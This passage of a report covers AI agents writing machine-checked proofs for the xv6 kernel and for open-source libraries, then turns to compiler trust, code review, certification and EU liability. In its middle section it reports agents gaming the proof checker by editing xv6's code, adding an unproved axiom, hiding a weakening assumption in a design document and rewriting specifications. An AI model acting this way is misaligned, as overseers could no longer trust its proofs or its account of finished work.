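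People write these proofs in a formal language such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, and a fairly small program checks every step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this suits language models because it doesn't matter if a model makes up nonsense. The checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model has to try again.

### The human baseline

The best-known proof of a kernel is for the seL4 microkernel. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* that the verified kernel has 8,700 lines of C and about 600 of assembly, and that its proof has roughly 200,000 lines of Isabelle. The original work took about 20 person-years.

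seL4's developers wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do, and a more detailed one that a computer can run. They then proved that the C code does only what the detailed specification allows, and that the detailed specification does only what the abstract one allows. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, put the simplest abstract specification at about 3,000 lines. Anything those lines rule out can't happen in the C code either. Researchers later extended the proof to the compiled program and to security properties, including limits on how information can flow between programs.

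The proof has gaps that matter for a comparison with xv6. According to Kaashoek and Zeldovich, it covers a single-core kernel that mostly runs without interruption. It does not model the address-translation hardware and assumes that the kernel uses it properly. It also leaves out devices that write directly to memory.

### A model of the whole machine

xv6 has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. It is a little shorter than seL4 but does more inside the kernel, including a file system, device drivers and pipes. It runs on several cores and accepts interrupts during system calls. Its authors, who include Kaashoek, did not design it with a proof in mind.

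A proof about a program needs an exact description of the machine that runs it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich started with the official model of a RISC-V processor, written in the Sail language. The model breaks each instruction into smaller steps, such as fetching it and translating its address. They added models of shared memory, the serial ports, the disk, the interrupt controller and power failures. The eight cores and the devices can take their steps in any order, so one core can be looking up a page-table entry while another changes it. The power can fail between any two steps.

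The proof is about the 8,725 instructions in the compiled kernel, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being right. It therefore had to deal with details that aren't visible in the C code. For example, xv6 at one point divides a number by 360, and the number is always an exact multiple of 360. This let the compiler, GCC, replace the slow division with a shift, which divides by 8, and a multiplication by a large constant, which for these numbers has the same effect as dividing by 45. The proof had to show that this replacement gives the right result.

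Even a small change to the C code moves instructions around and breaks much of the proof. The researchers moved 26 times to a new version of xv6. In the 25 cases they could measure, agents took a median of 35 minutes to repair the proof, and the longest repair took 12.2 hours.

To check the model, the researchers ran 77 short tests on the QEMU emulator, and many of them also on a RISC-V circuit board and a simulation of another processor. They found 35 differences from the model. For example, the model's disk carried out requests in the order they arrived, but QEMU's sometimes didn't. The first model also made each write visible to every core at once, which is simpler than how real machines behave. The researchers corrected both problems in the model and had the affected proofs redone, because the earlier proofs were valid only for a simpler computer than the one xv6 runs on.

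### Typing "echo hello world"

The September paper proved that the kernel always follows its own rules. Later revisions added a theorem about what a user sees. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or an error from a permitted list, such as a failure to start the program because memory ran out.

This simple statement covers much of the system. The kernel has to start, find the right programs on the disk, create a process for `echo`, give it the right memory and carry its output to the console. It must do this whatever the other cores are doing and whenever interrupts arrive. The theorem also covers the programs involved, including the shell that reads the command.

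The October version adds several commands and ways to combine them. A user can save a word to a file, run `sync` to make sure it reaches the disk, turn the power off and on, and search the file for the word. The theorem specifies what the search may print.

Some actions end the guarantee about output. If the user overwrites the shell with `echo xx > /sh`, the console may print anything, but the kernel still follows its own rules. An untrusted program in xv6's new sandbox can also print anything, including a fake prompt, so running one ends the guarantee until the next restart.

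To show that no program can corrupt the kernel, the proof considers every instruction a program might run in user mode. This revealed that RISC-V has an instruction that lets an ordinary program put its core to sleep, which the researchers had assumed was impossible. The instruction is harmless because the next timer interrupt wakes the core and returns control to the kernel, but they had to change the proof to allow for it.

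### The bugs in xv6

The project found 11 bugs in xv6, ten of them in the kernel and one in its text-search program, `grep`. Agents and researchers found many of these because they couldn't complete part of the proof. For example, one function changed the record of a process's parent while holding the wrong lock. The proof required ownership of that record, which came from holding a different lock.

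The scheduler had a form of the lost wake-up described at the start of this report. When it finds no program ready to run, it puts the core to sleep until the next interrupt. It should keep interrupts off between this check and sleep, but a leftover setting could turn them on. An interrupt could then make a program ready just after the check, and the core would go to sleep anyway.

Two of the bugs could not have shown up in QEMU. A RISC-V processor may keep old instructions in a cache after the kernel has loaded a new program into the same memory. The kernel has to clear them, and xv6 didn't. QEMU didn't keep old instructions this way in the researchers' tests. xv6 also didn't turn on a page-table feature that is off by default in the RISC-V standard but on in QEMU.

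Another bug was in `kill`, the system call that ends a process. Calling it with the number 0 marked an unused process slot as killed, so the next process to use that slot died as soon as it started. The bug broke none of the kernel's internal rules, and the researchers noticed it only when they had to write down what `kill` should do.

The proof also helped the researchers check a fix for a bug that could leave a deleted file's record stuck on the disk until the next restart. They weren't sure the fix was safe, because it worked differently from the rest of the file system. They added it to the official version of xv6 after proving the kernel correct with the fix in place.

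### What the researchers supplied

Kaashoek and Zeldovich supplied the overall method and much of the specifications' design. Their surviving records contain 6,058 prompts with about 160,000 words, roughly three times the length of their paper. Half the prompts had 13 words or fewer, and most asked for something like finishing the proof of one function. Claude Code ran for 2,153 hours, counting parallel sessions separately. About 9% of the sessions are missing from the records, so the true totals are higher. The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, excluding rented computers and the researchers' time.

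The agents were good at proving that a function met a clear specification, but poor at finding the right concepts for one. At first they described every file operation in terms of the bytes on the disk, and the specifications became too long and fragile to work with. The researchers made them define files and directories as objects in their own right, and the agents could then finish the proofs. Several other tasks went in circles for days until the researchers discarded the work and set a more precise goal. Three parts of the project needed three attempts each.

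Other agents could sometimes provide the missing criticism. One agent spent about two days revising a design for the proof of the disk cache without getting it to work. Two more agents then reviewed the design, passing it back and forth about ten times in a few hours. The original agent finished the proof in another two hours.

Agents also tried to get past the checker without proving what the researchers had asked for. One agent couldn't prove that a function for creating files was correct, because of a bug elsewhere that it had missed. In one attempt, it changed xv6's code to make the proof work. The researchers caught this because the agent had no permission to update the official copy. In another attempt, it added the fact it needed as an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. An automatic report of every axiom exposed the added axiom.

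A flaw in a theorem about power failures was harder to catch. The theorem was supposed to show that files survive a crash, but it didn't, because it assumed that the disk went back to its original contents at every restart. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full. They learned of it when they asked whether all the work was finished.

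Rocq can't detect a mistake like this, because the proof does follow from its assumptions. People still have to read the final theorem and the definitions it uses. For the theorem about typed commands, that means 4,627 lines plus the official processor model. Those lines are a tiny part of the whole proof but about 70% as long as xv6. Much of what they describe is the machine, so a proof of another kernel could reuse that part. The description of the permitted console output takes up 1,591 lines.

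### Lines of proof per line of code

The xv6 proof has about 240 lines for every line of the kernel, roughly 11 times the figure for seL4. The gap depends heavily on what one counts:

| Proof | Lines counted | Lines per line of kernel code |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | About 200,000 | About 22 |
| xv6, everything | 1,597,440 | 240 |
| xv6, without lines that tools generated | 1,266,274 | 190 |
| xv6, only the part about this kernel | 724,667 | 109 |

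The lower figures leave out material such as the processor model, the proofs of `echo` and other programs, and general rules that would also apply to other kernels. Counts of seL4's proof vary too. He and colleagues give more than 100,000 lines of proof for about 10,000 lines of C, or about ten to one.

The xv6 proof also works at the level of individual machine instructions and allows for several cores, interrupts, power failures and a disk that writes directly to memory. Each of these adds work that seL4's original proof avoided.

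The proof is also longer because AI wrote it. Human experts often use a single powerful command that searches for the details of a step, but the agents in the xv6 project wrote many details out in full because the checker can process them faster that way. When an agent later translated the whole development into Lean, the result was about half as long. A high ratio may reflect style as much as difficulty.

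The difference in human effort is more impressive. Two people working for 102 days put in at most about seven person-months, compared with 20 person-years for seL4. But some of the saving must come from factors other than AI, including better logics than seL4's developers had and Kaashoek's knowledge of xv6. Nobody has measured how long the same proof would take without AI.

### Language models on seL4's theorems

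Two 2026 studies tested models on theorems from the seL4 project that people had already proved. The best earlier result was from GPT-4, which proved 27.06% of 340 selected theorems.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained AutoReal-Prover, a small model with about 7 billion parameters, on roughly 200,000 proof steps, each with an explanation of why it works. The model wrote whole proofs without seeing the checker's response to each step. It proved 51.67% of 660 theorems that were not in its training data.

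He and his colleagues had a model suggest one proof step at a time. Isabelle tried each suggestion, and other tools discarded any that led to a false statement or to a position the search had already reached. For one theorem about adding numbers, the model suggested 8,445 steps, and this filter removed nearly three quarters of them. If the search failed, they ran Sledgehammer, Isabelle's own automatic prover, as a last attempt.

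This system proved 77.6% of the theorems with a version of Mistral-7B trained on seL4 proofs. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, proved 70.4%, and Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3%. Mistral proved 69.8% of a harder group of theorems from parts of the project that weren't in its training data.

These figures don't mean that AI could do three quarters of the work on seL4. The system proved only about 20% of the theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines. The theorems it proved accounted for 36.2% of the lines of human proof in the test. People had also done much of the hard work already, by deciding what to prove and dividing it into small theorems.

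In the one example that He and colleagues describe, two larger general-purpose models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, failed to prove a theorem that takes a human expert three steps, and they cited supporting theorems that don't exist. Both models are old by late-2026 standards. The xv6 project is better evidence of what current agents can do, because its agents worked on a large unfinished proof and could use the checker's error messages.

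### Proofs for 123 libraries

The largest set of AI-written proofs covers ordinary software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a joint project with Theorem, a formal verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or about 1.5 million per library.

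The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously tests open-source software with random inputs. Each fuzz test, or entry point, is a small program that passes its input to part of a library. Claude's proofs covered 239 of them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Each proof shows that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed internal check, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so years of fuzzing can try almost none of them.

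The guarantee covers a broad range of inputs, but it only rules out crashes. An image library that never crashed would satisfy it even if it produced the wrong image every time. With about two entry points per library, the proofs may also miss functions that the fuzz tests never call.

The test programs each run as a single thread, so the proofs don't cover the concurrency that makes kernels hard. The proofs also assume a RISC-V processor and a model of how Linux behaves. A bug in the real Linux kernel that corrupted a program's memory could still make a proved library fail, so the kernel remains in the library's trusted computing base (TCB).

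The project is evidence that the approach works beyond a single teaching kernel, but it isn't fully independent of the xv6 work, because the two share an author, Zeldovich, and both used Claude.

### What a proof leaves open

The page allocator from the beginning of this section shows that a proof can be correct even when the specification omits important requirements. An allocator that always returns 0 never gives a page to two owners, so it satisfies the invariant. It also satisfies the postcondition for `alloc`, which doesn't restrict when a request may fail. The specification also doesn't require the allocator to erase pages, so a new owner might be able to read the previous owner's passwords.

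We could fix both problems by also requiring `alloc` to succeed if any page is free and to fill the page with zeros. But somebody has to think of these requirements. Ding and colleagues argue that as proofs become easier to automate, writing specifications is becoming one of the main obstacles. They add that AI-written code makes this harder because its developers often don't know in detail what each function should do. If a model drafts the specification from the code alone, it can record a bug as intended behaviour, as with the keyword list in the Claude C compiler.

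The model of the machine can be wrong too. The official RISC-V model had a bug that let a core, when recording that it had used a page, restore a page-table entry that another core had just deleted. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the bug when they couldn't prove that the page tables stayed consistent, and the model's developers agreed it was real. The corrected model still describes only one design for the cache of page-table entries, and QEMU behaves differently. The proof also assumes stricter rules about the order of memory accesses than the RISC-V standard requires, so it doesn't cover every chip that follows the standard.

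The xv6 theorem limits what the system may do but doesn't require it to do anything. A kernel that froze before printing its first prompt would satisfy the theorem. The researchers therefore ran an ordinary test, in which they started xv6 in QEMU and checked that `echo` prints its text. Their rules for individual functions do require the kernel to take its spinlocks (locks that a core waits for in a loop) in a fixed order, which in practice prevents cores from waiting forever for each other's spinlocks. But they haven't proved that every program eventually gets to run. The kernel can also halt deliberately when it runs out of certain resources, such as space for records of open files.

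The theorem doesn't cover leaks between processes either. A program can produce correct output while information about it leaks to another program. Ruling out leaks takes a different kind of theorem, which shows that if two runs differ only in a secret in program A, program B gets the same results in both. seL4 has proofs of this kind.

Even that may not stop a timing attack. Suppose A uses a secret key to choose which table entry to read. The read pushes some of B's data out of a cache they share. B then times its own reads, finds the slow one, and works out part of the key. The kernel has given B no access to A's memory, and every instruction has returned the right value. The Sail model defines what instructions do but not how long they take on a real chip, so a proof based on it can't rule out this attack.

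These gaps are a good reason to state exactly what was proved, but a poor reason to dismiss proofs. Testing has most of the same gaps, since it also needs an oracle and usually covers one kind of machine. A proof at least removes doubt about inputs and timings that nobody tried.

### AI code with an AI proof

Kleppmann would prefer AI-generated code with an AI-written proof to code written by hand. For kernels, the public examples so far have only part of this combination:

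| System | Who wrote the code | Main evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | People | A machine-checked proof by people |
| xv6 | People | A machine-checked proof by AI agents, with people directing |
| TinyMonOS | An AI agent | Tests by the same agent |
| SpecOS | AI agents, from a specification of xv6 | xv6's 70 tests and AI reviews |

No public kernel seems to have both code and a machine-checked proof written by AI, though an unpublished or little-known one may exist. Monperrus relied on tests for TinyMonOS. SpecOS, which Zhang and colleagues built with OSFoundry, comes closer because it has detailed specifications, but they are not in a form a proof checker can use.

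SpecOS would be a natural candidate for a first attempt. The existing proof of xv6 wouldn't carry over directly, because it is tied to the exact bytes of xv6. But about 265,000 lines of that project deal with the machine and the logic instead of xv6, and many of the descriptions of what system calls should do might also be reusable. Agents could also change code to make it easier to prove correct, which Kaashoek and Zeldovich mostly chose not to do.

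That freedom would carry a risk, because if the same agent could edit the code, the proof and the specification, the easiest way to finish might be to weaken the specification. People would need to approve the specification separately and, as with tests, prevent the agent from editing it. When the xv6 project kept specifications and proofs in one file, agents sometimes rewrote a specification to make its proof easier. The project took a similar precaution by putting them in separate files, which showed the agents what they were allowed to edit.

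## Compilers, upkeep and responsibility

Even if a kernel's source code is correct, the people who rely on it also depend on the compiler, which turns the source into the binary, the file of machine instructions that they run. They depend on whoever checked the code, and on someone to repair it for as long as they use it. If the kernel fails and hurts somebody, a court may still have to decide who is responsible.

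### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, argued in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) that a compiler can add a fault that appears in no source file. He started with a harmless example. C programmers write `\v` for the vertical tab, character number 11. The C compiler is itself written in C, and its rule for this symbol amounts to "when you read `\v`, produce `\v`", with no mention of the number 11. A programmer had to type the number once, compile the compiler, and then replace the number with `\v`. From then on, each compiler binary passed the number to the next.

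A mistake could survive in the same way. If the programmer had typed 12, the final source would look right, but every compiler built from it would still produce 12.

Thompson showed that someone could deliberately make a compiler add a flaw that isn't in the source code. When his altered compiler compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password. When it compiled its own source, it added both alterations to the new compiler binary. Thompson could then delete the alterations from the compiler's source, and nobody who read the source of either program would find anything wrong.

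He did try it. According to the online notes *Trusting Trust*, a colleague discovered the altered compiler because a mistake made it grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. Russ Cox later got the original code running again, as described in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (research!rsc, 2023).

### Checking one compiler with another

TinyMonOS's toolchain passed a fixed-point test. GCC built the first version, Stage 1, and the toolchain then compiled Stages 2 and 3 from its own source, which came out identical. Monperrus took this as proof that the toolchain no longer depended on GCC, but later conceded Thompson's point that later versions can still inherit what GCC put into the first.

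The concession is correct. If GCC had put a self-copying fault into Stage 1, Stages 2 and 3 would both contain it and still match. The test would have caught Thompson's compiler only because of the extra byte. GCC is very unlikely to have inserted such a fault into TinyMonOS, since it would have had to recognise a compiler that didn't exist yet. This gap in the test matters more for a toolchain that many people use.

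Wheeler, in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a better test. Suppose we have the source of compiler A and a suspect binary that A supposedly produced by compiling itself:

1. Compile A's source with an unrelated compiler, T. The result, X, should behave like A, although its bytes will differ because T translates code in its own way.
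2. Compile A's source again, this time with X, to get Y.
3. Compare Y with the suspect binary.

Y and the suspect binary should be identical, because both come from compiling A's source with a program that behaves like A. If the suspect binary has a hidden fault that T lacks, X and Y will lack it too, so Y won't match the suspect binary.

T can have hidden faults as long as they don't affect this test. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers, and the tester can choose T after the attack. The method requires A to produce the same output every time it compiles the same source. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including GCC and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

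A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source, so somebody still has to read the source. It also gives no evidence about the processor. Thompson warned that a fault in microcode, the lowest-level instructions inside a processor, would be almost impossible to detect, and Wheeler accepts that comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files.

Monperrus could run a version of this test with little effort by building Stage 1 with another C compiler, such as Clang, and checking whether Stage 2 comes out the same. The test would be harder for Ginux and nanokrnl because they depend on the standard Rust compiler, which is itself written largely in Rust and which few other compilers can build.

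The xv6 proof doesn't require trusting the compiler, because it is about the bytes of the finished kernel. If GCC had added a fault that made the theorem false, nobody could have completed the proof. But Kaashoek and Zeldovich still have to trust the proof checker, Rocq, which is also a compiled program. Their later translation of the proof into Lean helps, since a separate checker would be unlikely to accept an invalid proof that a corrupted Rocq had accepted. The theorem also assumes that the right bytes are in memory whenever the machine starts, so on a real computer people would have to trust whatever loads them.

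### When one model writes the code and the tests

A model's tests can miss a fault in its own code when both reflect the same misunderstanding. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this on short Python tasks. They had five models write programs, kept incorrect ones that didn't crash, and asked the models for tests. Tests written before the code detected 25% of the faults, compared with 14% for tests written after the faulty code. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help.

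These were mostly small, cheap models, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so better ones would probably catch more. It still makes sense to have a model that hasn't seen the code write tests from the specification.

That removes only part of the problem. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that model-written tests caught at most about 30% of faults, even when the model was given a description of the correct behaviour and inputs that triggered the faults. Since the model already had those inputs, much of the remaining difficulty must be in working out the correct result for each one.

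A different model might make different mistakes. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested this in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* by repeating a well-known 1986 experiment. In the original, 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program, and their programs often failed on the same inputs. The new study used 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. The researchers ran the 48 programs that passed an initial screen on a million random inputs each.

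Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 if they had failed independently. Among programs that failed at least once, 87 of the 158 pairs from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of these programs made the same geometry mistake. They had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and they used the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1), that circle has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain them. Other shared failures came from an ambiguity in the specification, which a second model can't be expected to resolve.

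The researchers also grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote on each output. This cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. But one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and without it the average before voting would have been about 173. Voting therefore protects well against one unusually bad program, but only weakly against a mistake that most of the programs share.

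Running several kernels and using the majority result is difficult, because two correct kernels may run programs in different orders. Developers could still give the kernels the same system calls and investigate every difference in the results.

People are probably less likely than another model to repeat a model's mistakes. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that models' errors clustered tightly, while human errors varied much more. An established program is an even better check where one exists, as Linux does for Ginux. A kernel with a new design has no such reference, so a person who understands its purpose should approve the specification.

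### Reproducible builds and records

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same bytes. To achieve this, developers usually have to remove details such as the build date. Outsiders can then check that a downloaded kernel came from the published source, and that nothing else got in on the machine where the agent worked. The check is useful only if somebody does it, and *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* points out that almost nobody compares Linux binaries with their source.

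Suiche also wants the "authoring pipeline" to be reproducible. That is much harder, because the same prompt can produce different code each time and companies retire old models. It is also less important, because human programming isn't reproducible either and developers can repair a kernel as long as they have its source and tools.

A full record of the agent's work would be more useful. It should include the prompts, the model version, the failed tests and the name of whoever approved each change to the specification. An investigator could then find out whether an agent had weakened a test just before the code passed it, which might not be clear from the finished code.

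### How long it would take to read Ginux

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied developers reviewing their own programs. Those who read no more than 200 lines an hour found more than half of the defects. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the same figure as an upper limit for careful review. For Ginux:

`139,000 lines ÷ 200 lines per hour = 695 hours`

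One person reading 40 hours a week would need more than 17 weeks to check the agent's eleven days of output. Keeping up with the agent would have taken 63 hours of reading a day, or about eight people doing nothing else. These estimates may be too low, because reading someone else's kernel is probably slower than reading one's own small program.

Formal inspections take longer. NASA (2013) suggests covering at most 10 pages of code an hour in a meeting of at least three people. A slide from the University of Washington's *Inspection rate* allows 40 person-hours for 500 statements, including preparation.

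| Method | Time for 139,000 lines |
|---|---|
| One reader at 200 lines an hour | 695 hours |
| NASA meetings with three people, assuming 50 lines a page | 834 person-hours, plus preparation |
| University of Washington's rate, counting each line as a statement | 11,120 person-hours, or about 5.6 person-years |

The total for Ginux includes test code and presumably some comments and blank lines, so the last figure is probably too high. But reviewers can't skip the tests, since tests can contain the same mistakes as the code.

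Few large human-written systems have been inspected this way from end to end either, but in those systems at least one person usually understood each part when it was new.

### Maintaining code that nobody fully understands

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) uses the term "comprehension debt" for working code that enters a system before people understand it. One developer in the study said that when such code fails, "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it". Such teams rely on existing tests to check whether the repair worked.

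Developers interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) complained of small regressions and constant patches, and noticed that models copy bad patterns already in the code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns of a feedback loop in which shallow reviews leave people less able to do thorough ones. One rule it quotes requires humans to write any code that touches security or core data structures, which would rule out an AI-written kernel. These studies report opinions and don't measure how often AI-written code fails.

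There is some evidence that agents can do the maintenance. Claude Opus 4.8 took over the kernel that Fable 5 had started, and Claude Code repaired GNU Mach. A model can also read 139,000 lines in far less than 695 hours.

I find this reply persuasive for routine repairs, but less so for a security flaw that attackers are already using. Some AI-written Linux patches stopped a crash without fixing its cause, and a team that doesn't understand the code may not notice. The team may also lose access to its model. *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* reports that a US export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for every customer within days of its release. Anthropic has since released newer models, but a kernel may need an urgent patch while its team has no access to a model.

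A team could reduce both risks without reading all the code. It could keep a second company's model ready and make sure a few people understand the riskiest parts, such as the locking rules and the code that assigns ownership of each page of memory.

### What certification requires

In aviation and some other fields, developers have to give an outside body evidence that their software is fit for use. Three widely used standards require different kinds of evidence.

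DO-178C, from 2011, covers software in aircraft. At its strictest level, for software whose failure could cause a crash, developers must meet 71 objectives, many with an independent check. They must trace each requirement to the code and tests that cover it. Tests must also show that every condition in a decision can change the result by itself. A rule such as "if the aircraft is on the ground and the brakes work" needs at least three tests. If the compiler adds instructions that don't correspond to the source, developers must verify those too.

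The IEC 61508 standard covers safety equipment, such as the emergency shutdown system of a chemical plant. For a function in continuous use, its highest level allows less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Testing can't realistically establish a rate that low for complex software, so the standard relies heavily on prescribed development methods, records and independent assessment. It also calls for evidence about compilers and other tools whose output ends up in the running program.

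The Common Criteria deal with security. The developer states what the product protects and against which threats, and a laboratory examines the design, repeats some tests and looks for weaknesses. At higher assurance levels the laboratory also sees source code, and the highest level requires formal methods. A certificate applies to a particular version and configuration, so while Ginux was being developed, a certificate for it would have been out of date within a day.

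DO-178C, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 and the 2022 edition of the Common Criteria predate today's coding agents and have no separate rules for AI-written code. In principle, a developer can submit such code with the same evidence as any other. To skip some checks by trusting the agent's output, the developer would first have to qualify the agent as a tool under DO-178C. That would be very difficult because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

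NASA's 2013 standard similarly recommended that people inspect the output of older code generators, especially in safety-critical systems. An ISO technical report from 2024, TR 5469, discusses using AI to develop safety functions, but it offers guidance, not requirements.

AI may save less money on certified software than on other software, because writing the code is only a small part of the work. It could save more if agents also produced evidence that others could check. In aviation, the DO-333 supplement already lets developers use formal proofs in place of some tests.

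### Who is liable in the European Union

Suiche writes that "the model wrote it" is not an acceptable answer when someone finds a security flaw in a kernel. The Linux project makes a person responsible by requiring a human to sign each patch. European law puts the main responsibility on the company that sells the product.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most products with software or a network connection. Under its timetable, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to assess security risks, keep a list of software components, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Operating systems are subject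 to stricter rules on proving compliance, and hypervisors to stricter rules still.

These duties don't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the code. Free software that nobody supplies commercially is largely exempt, so Ginux, as a free research prototype, probably creates few duties. A company that sold a router running Ginux would have all of these duties. Its engineers would need to understand a kernel flaw well enough to report it within days, which is hard if nobody knows the code.

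The new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation and counts software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, which is another reason to keep records. Manufacturers can also be liable for failing to supply a security update.

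Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, mainly for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. It would not have covered businesses' losses from the CrowdStrike outage, where compensation depends on contracts and other national law. The directive exempts free software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its product is liable for damage caused by defects in it.

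It's less clear when the company that supplied the model would be liable. The directive treats AI systems as software, so a model can be a defective product. Courts would still have to decide whether a bug in a kernel the model wrote counts as a defect in the model, especially if the kernel's seller was supposed to check the code.

### The case for rewriting old C

Suiche thinks AI will eventually make it worthwhile to replace much of the old C code the internet runs on. Companies have kept this code because rewriting it is expensive and risky. Rust would prevent most of its memory-safety errors, and a model would greatly reduce the cost of writing the replacement. Suiche argues that once people can verify AI-written systems well enough to trust them, rebuilding the code will be cheaper than continuing to patch it.

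Suiche would rewrite applications in Rust first, then libraries and services, drivers, the kernel, and finally hypervisors and firmware. The kernel can contain a crash in an application, whereas a mistake in firmware can leave a machine unable to start or download a fix, so this order gives developers practice before they reach the most dangerous code. But a single encryption library may be part of thousands of programs, so even a small, early rewrite could do a lot of damage. The new Rust applications would also keep depending on a C kernel for years.

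A rewrite can introduce new bugs too. Old code contains years of fixes, and other programs may rely on its undocumented behaviour. Rust doesn't prevent logic errors or, in "unsafe" code, memory errors like the one in nanokrnl's crash dumps.

Developers can get some of the benefit with less work. Google's security team reported in 2024 that memory-safety bugs had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, mainly because developers wrote new code in memory-safe languages. They left most of the old code in place.

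The strongest objection is that better verification, which Suiche says must come first, would also help old code. The xv6 proof and Claude's proofs for open-source libraries both covered existing code. If proofs become cheap, a company could prove that its old C code has no memory errors and keep the behaviour its users rely on. Rewriting would still make sense for code that is too tangled to prove or maintain. For other code, the choice would depend on whether proving the old code costs less than replacing it and gathering the evidence needed to trust the new code.
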